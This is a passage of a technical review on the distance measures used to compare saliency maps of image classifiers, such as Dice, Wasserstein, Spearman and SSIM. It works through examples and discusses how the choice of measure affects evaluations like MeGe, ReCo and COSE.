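ReCo, or relative consistency, also uses the pairs in which only one network is correct. The saliency maps of such a pair should be further apart, since the same explanation can't account for contradictory predictions. Each threshold on the distance gets a score, which is the fraction of distances up to the threshold that come from pairs with two correct networks, plus the fraction of larger distances that come from pairs with one wrong network, minus 1. ReCo is the highest score over all thresholds.

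Suppose both networks are correct in three pairs, with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and one network is wrong in two other pairs, with distances of 0.4 and 0.7. The mean of the first three distances is 0.27, so MeGe is 1/(1 + 0.27), or 0.79. The best threshold for ReCo is 0.5. Three of the four distances up to 0.5 come from pairs where both networks are correct, and the only larger distance comes from a pair where one is wrong, so ReCo is 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75.

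Doubling all five distances would lower MeGe to 0.65 but leave ReCo at 0.75, because ReCo depends only on the order of the distances. Dice and IoU therefore always give the same ReCo, although they can rank saliency methods differently by MeGe. MeGe also depends on the unit of the Wasserstein distance. An average distance of 5 pixels on a 224 by 224 map gives a MeGe of 0.17 in pixels, but 0.98 if the analyst divides the distance by the image width.

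Some of the published MeGe scores don't fit the formula. Fel and colleagues chose the Spearman distance, which is one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation. This distance can't exceed 1, so MeGe should be at least 0.5, but they report 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, which would require an average distance of 1.8. They apparently rescaled the distance or calculated the score in another way. This wouldn't change the order of the methods if they treated them all alike.

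In a basic check on 175 networks, both scores fell as the researchers degraded the networks more severely, so the Spearman distance is sensitive enough to detect a badly degraded network. The researchers did not report the same experiment with Dice or Wasserstein, so we can't tell from it which distance detects the damage best.

### The moving spot and the noise test

The six candidates were the 1-Wasserstein distance, Dice, Spearman, SSIM, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The researchers ran two tests on artificial maps. In the first, a spot moved from a left corner of a 32 by 32 image to the right corner through 100 successive maps, and they measured the distance from the first map to each of the others, which should grow as the spot moves away. In the second,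 they added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to a map, repeated each strength 50 times, and checked whether the distance from the clean map grew with the noise.

All six measures passed both tests, although SSIM and the ℓ2 norm varied more between repeats of the noise test. The moving-spot result is surprising because most of these measures don't take position into account. Stefani and colleagues point out that the Jensen–Shannon and chi-square measures stay the same if the pixels of both maps are shuffled in the same way. This is also true of Dice, Spearman and the two norms. Once a sharp-edged spot no longer overlaps its starting position, moving it further is equivalent to such a shuffle, so these measures can't increase any more.

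If the spot were 4 pixels wide, for example, it would lose all overlap after about 14 of the 100 steps, and Dice would stay constant for the rest. A curve that rises and then levels off never decreases, so it can pass the test. The test therefore doesn't distinguish measures that reflect how far the spot has moved from those that only show that it has moved.

In the plots, the Wasserstein axis runs to about 0.4 for the moving spot and 0.1 for the noise, while the Dice axis runs to about 0.8 for the spot and 0.6 for the noise. Relative to movement, noise seems to increase the Dice distance much more than the Wasserstein distance. How much more would depend on the strength of the noise and the size of the spot.

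The remark that Dice is unstable and Wasserstein requires a lot of computation follows the noise test. It is evidence that the researchers ran into both problems, but it doesn't establish whether 50 highlighted pixels are too few for Dice or whether a particular evaluation is too large for Wasserstein. The amount of computation also differed a lot between their datasets, because the ImageNet pictures were 224 by 224 pixels and those in the other three datasets were between 28 by 28 and 64 by 64.

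### Is the Spearman distance a better choice?

Fel and colleagues chose Spearman correlation because they see a saliency map as a ranking of pixels by their influence on the prediction. It needs no threshold and is quick to compute, since sorting 50,176 scores takes under a million comparisons, which can be done in milliseconds. It also stays the same if a saliency method squares all its positive scores, whereas the Wasserstein distance and soft Dice change, so it is useful for comparing methods whose scores have different scales.

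They also cite earlier work, including studies by Ghorbani and Adebayo and their colleagues. Adebayo's results give some support to rank correlation, which picked up a visible resemblance between maps, but in Ghorbani's experiments the shift in the centre of mass tracked visible changes best. The earlier studies show that rank correlation was commonly used, so using it makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but they do not show that it is the most accurate measure.

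#### Small areas hardly affect the ranking

The top 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 map make up 0.2 percent of its pixels. Suppose a second map is identical except that those 100 pixels have swapped scores with 100 others chosen at random. The two top-100 areas share no pixels, so their Dice distance is 1, but the Spearman distance between the full maps is only about 0.008.

The Dice distance can also be 0 while the Spearman distance is about 0.99, if two maps have the same top 100 pixels in the same order but rank all the others at random. Most pixels of a gradient map have low scores whose order may be largely noise, and Spearman gives each of them as much weight as a pixel at the peak. Spearman avoids the instability of Dice on small areas mainly because small areas have almost no effect on its value.

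#### Zeros

Many saliency maps have large areas of zeros, which all tie for the lowest rank if the map has no negative scores. Suppose a fraction *q* of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining pixels are in unrelated orders. With average ranks for ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2}$$

With half the pixels at zero, this gives 0.86, or a Spearman distance of 0.14, for two maps that agree only on where the zeros are. This matters for methods that multiply the gradient by the picture, such as Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, because every black pixel gets a score of zero. On Fashion-MNIST, where clothes appear on a black background, Integrated Gradients had a MeGe of 0.90, compared with 0.30 for the plain gradient map. Fel and colleagues suspect that multiplying by the picture inflates MeGe in this way.

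Some programs can make the problem worse by ranking tied pixels in the order in which they are stored. Two maps that each have 100 highlighted pixels in different places and zeros everywhere else then have a Spearman distance of about 0.01, compared with 0.998 when tied pixels share their average rank.

#### The absolute value

The Spearman distance uses the absolute value of the rank correlation, so it is 0 for maps with reversed rankings, just as it is for maps with identical rankings. If one map highlights the left half of an image and the other the right half, their rank correlation is −1 and their Spearman distance is 0, but their Dice distance is 1 and their Wasserstein distance is half the width of the image.

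Adebayo's team instead took absolute values of the scores before ranking them, which removes the sign of the evidence but keeps its position.

Less artificial maps have the same problem. Suppose one map has a smooth round peak in the top-left corner, with scores that fall steadily away from it, and the other has the same peak in the bottom-right corner. The pixels that rank highest in one map rank lowest in the other, so the correlation is about −0.9 and the Spearman distance is only about 0.1. If the second peak started in the top-left corner and moved along the diagonal, the distance would rise to 1 near the centre of the image and then fall again. If it moved along the top edge instead, the correlation would end near zero, so a moving-spot test along one edge would not reveal this failure.

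ReCo uses the absolute value of the correlation, which could count against a good saliency method. If two networks make contradictory predictions and their maps have opposite rankings, the maps are as different as they can be, but the distance is 0. Using one minus the correlation, without the absolute value, avoids this and keeps all the practical advantages of Spearman.

### One small spot under seven measures

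The table compares the distances in a worked example. The first map is 224 by 224 and has a highlighted square 10 pixels wide, with scores of 1 inside and 0 outside. In the first three columns, the second map has the same square moved sideways. In the last column, the square stays in place, but each map gets its own random background noise, with scores below one ten-thousandth of the peak. Dice uses a threshold at half the maximum.

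| Distance | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 50 pixels | Moved 150 pixels | Faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| One minus Pearson | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Below 0.01 |
| Chi-square | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Below 0.01 |
| One minus SSIM | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Wasserstein, in pixels | 1 | 50 | 150 | Below 0.1 |

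For sharp-edged areas of equal size, several alternatives are equivalent or nearly equivalent to Dice. Spearman and Pearson differ from it by at most 0.002 here, the Jensen–Shannon distance equals it, and the chi-square distance is exactly twice as large. Replacing Dice with one of them removes the need for a threshold but not the sensitivity of small areas to shifts. They behave differently from Dice only when the maps have gradual edges or scores in the background.

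SSIM is the odd one out. Daroya and colleagues, who used it in their COSE evaluation, give this formula for maps *x* and *y* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ*xy*:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The constants, which they give as 0.01 and 0.03, prevent division by very small numbers. But a map with a small highlighted area also has a small variance. For the 10-pixel square the variance is 0.002, so $C_2$ dominates, and two such squares in different places have an SSIM of 0.88. Two squares 50 pixels wide that don't overlap have an SSIM of 0.20. A large constant in the Dice formula likewise makes any two small areas score as similar.

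The constants are usually the squares of these numbers, 0.0001 and 0.0009, and Daroya and colleagues may have listed the numbers before squaring. With the squared values, the SSIM of the two small squares would be 0.18. Many programs also average SSIM over small windows. Every window that is black in both maps then counts as perfect agreement, which again makes small areas look similar. An analyst who uses SSIM should report the constants and the window size.

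### Tests on fixation maps

The most thorough comparison of such measures comes from research on where people look. Bylinskii and colleagues tested eight measures on the MIT Saliency Benchmark, for which 39 people each viewed 300 photographs. The measures included the Wasserstein distance, called earth mover's distance (EMD), and histogram intersection (SIM).

In one experiment, they set some of the salient pixels in each photograph's fixation map to zero, choosing them at random from the pixels above the map's average. They expressed the loss in score as a percentage of the gap between a perfect score and the score of a uniform map.

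| Salient pixels deleted | EMD | Pearson | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 2 | 15 | 33 |
| 50 percent | 3 | 30 | 61 |
| 75 percent | 17 | 50 | 82 |

EMD hardly changes because the deleted pixels are scattered, so some importance nearly always remains close to each one. Likewise, if an analyst randomly deleted three quarters of the pixels in a solid highlighted square, the Dice coefficient with the original would drop to 0.40, but the Wasserstein distance would be only a pixel or two.

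This tolerance suits gradient maps if the exact pixels are mostly noise, but it doesn't extend to missing a whole region. If a map misses one of two equal spots that are 100 pixels apart, half of its mass has to move 100 pixels, which gives a distance of 50.

#### Credit for looking at the middle

The benchmark also included simple predictions made without a model, such as the fixation map of a different photograph chosen at random. This prediction was 28 percent of the way from a uniform map to a perfect score by EMD, 20 percent by Pearson correlation and less than 2 percent by SIM. People tend to look at the middle of any photograph, so the wrong map still has much of its mass in roughly the right area, which improves its EMD score.

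Saliency maps of classifiers may also tend to highlight the centre, because photographers usually put the main object there. The Wasserstein distance between two unrelated maps could then be fairly small, as it was between the maps of different retinal scans.

Under EMD, a single viewer's fixations also predicted everyone else's slightly better than a plain blob in the centre of the image did (3.48 against 3.72, where lower is better). Under SIM, the blob did better (0.45 against 0.38, where higher is better). One person's fixation map is sparse, so it misses many places where others looked, and SIM penalises these omissions heavily. An evaluation with SIM or Dice could therefore score diffuse saliency maps above sparse ones that are about as close to the target.

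#### Similar rankings at a higher cost

Despite these differences, EMD and measures that take less computation ranked the models on the benchmark similarly. Bylinskii and colleagues compared the rankings by EMD, SIM, Pearson correlation and two scores based on individual fixation points. The correlation between any two of these rankings was between 0.76 and 0.98. The researchers suggest that models at the time made large mistakes, such as missing an object completely, more often than small errors of position. EMD adds little if most errors are large, and they expected that this might change as models improved.

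It is uncertain how far this applies to explanations of classifiers. In a stability test, the networks all do the same task about equally well, and many differences between their maps could be small shifts. Wasserstein and overlap measures differ most on small shifts, so their rankings may well agree less.

Bylinskii and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which online participants saw pairs of predicted maps and chose the one that looked closer to the true fixation map. The ranking of models based on these choices agreed best with SIM, Pearson correlation and a score that averages a map's standardised values at the fixation points, and least with EMD and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. People apparently judged by the brightest locations and how compact they were, and hardly noticed faint values.

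This result is evidence against EMD as a measure of visual similarity, but EMD's sensitivity to faint backgrounds probably explains part of it. Removing the faint scores first might have improved the agreement. Some evaluations also need to measure something other than visual similarity. A stability test checks whether two networks rely on the same part of the image, and a viewer's impression of the heat maps is only indirect evidence of that.

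For benchmarks like MIT's, Bylinskii and colleagues recommended either Pearson correlation or the score based on fixation points. They advised against EMD because it takes a lot of computation and is difficult to optimise a model for. The difficulty of optimisation doesn't matter when comparing finished saliency maps, and the computation matters much less on a small grid. They consider EMD potentially useful for applications that can tolerate small errors of position.

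### What recent evaluations use

Recent evaluations have mostly chosen cheap measures. Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM because its design is based on human perception. Their COSE score combines two quantities. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when a change to the image leaves the predicted class the same, and sensitivity is the average of one minus SSIM when the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because they used the network from an earlier stage of training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

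$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

Combining consistency and sensitivity in COSE offers some protection against a poor distance. If SSIM were 0.95 for every pair of maps, consistency would be 0.95 but sensitivity only 0.05, and COSE would be 0.095. A distance that makes all maps look different would also give a low COSE. Many other evaluations test only stability or only sensitivity, so a nearly constant distance could go unnoticed.

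*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which covers Grad-CAM and related methods, describes a stability test that masks an image with its own saliency map, computes a new map from the masked image and measures the Pearson correlation between the two maps. Multiplying a map by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so a uniform background has no effect, though it could dominate a Wasserstein distance.

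Stefani and colleagues report three measures side by side in their comparison with human gaze. They adopted them from an earlier study of gaze on faces. For maps *P* and *Q* that each sum to one, the Jensen–Shannon and chi-square similarities are

$$\text{JS}=1-\tfrac12\sum_iP_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}-\tfrac12\sum_iQ_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad \chi^2=1-\sum_i\frac{(P_i-Q_i)^2}{P_i+Q_i}$$

where *M* is the average of the two maps. The Jensen–Shannon similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the chi-square similarity from −1 to 1. The third measure is Pearson correlation. Stefani and colleagues argue that the three are complementary, but none of them takes account of how far apart two highlighted areas are. A saliency map that highlights a spot just beside the place where the radiologist looked gets no more credit than one that highlights the opposite lung.

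### Does the choice change which saliency method wins?

In the gaze study, researchers scored the same maps with all three measures, which allows a direct check. The table shows the averages for the test images of birds and chest X-rays. ViTLRP and MambaLRP trace a prediction back through a vision transformer and a Mamba network, respectively, and "frozen" means the researchers kept most of the transformer's weights fixed while training it for the task.

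| Saliency method | Birds, JS | Birds, Pearson | X-rays, JS | X-rays, chi-square | X-rays, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Score-CAM | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| ViTLRP | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| ViTLRP, frozen | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| MambaLRP | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

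On birds, Jensen–Shannon, chi-square and Pearson correlation rank the methods in the same order, except that Pearson correlation swaps the top two, which are practically tied. On faces, all three measures give the same order. On X-rays, Jensen–Shannon and chi-square still give the same order, but the order by Pearson correlation is almost unrelated to it (rank correlation −0.14).

The choice of measure would therefore have seemed unimportant in a test on photographs alone. The X-ray results also show that using several measures adds little protection if they are as closely related as Jensen–Shannon and chi-square.

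MambaLRP's first place on X-rays is uncertain. It comes from 107 test images, and on the 976 training images Score-CAM was narrowly ahead by both Jensen–Shannon (0.743 to 0.738) and chi-square (0.747 to 0.734). Stefani and colleagues identify MambaLRP on X-rays as the only pairing whose scores shifted markedly between the two sets. Scoring a uniform map as well would have helped check whether MambaLRP scores highly only because its maps are diffuse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses trivial maps in this way to expose weaknesses in other scores.

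Daroya and colleagues got similar results with SSIM and Pearson correlation, but the choice of measure could still have changed which saliency method ranked first, because the top two scores were close. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 65 percent of their combinations of network and dataset, but overall it scored 64.7 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for the second-best method, BlurIG.

Comparing different studies is less informative. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM++ had the highest MeGe (0.82) of the seven methods that Fel and colleagues tested. In the COSE evaluation, which used a ResNet50 network on the same dataset, it had the lowest score of seven methods (42.8 percent). One study used Spearman and the other SSIM, but they also used different networks and tested different things. MeGe measures only stability, while COSE also measures whether the map changes when the prediction does. A method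 that always highlights the same broad area could score well on MeGe and badly on COSE, whichever distance was used.

Other evaluation settings can also determine which method scores best. A common test deletes pixels in order of importance, replaces them with a baseline value such as black, and records how quickly the class score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that, for a simple linear model with a baseline of zero, any method that ranks pixels differently from gradient times input must get a worse score, so the choice of baseline determines which method wins. This test doesn't use a distance between maps, so it is only a parallel, but it is a reason not to rely on the ranking from a single configuration.

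None of these comparisons of rankings includes Dice or Wasserstein. Adding them would be fairly easy, because Stefani and colleagues have published all their heat maps. Scoring the six methods on the 107 test X-rays would mean computing 642 distances. On one graphics processor, this would take roughly 11 hours for Wasserstein, at about a minute per distance on 224 by 224 maps, and less than a second for Dice.
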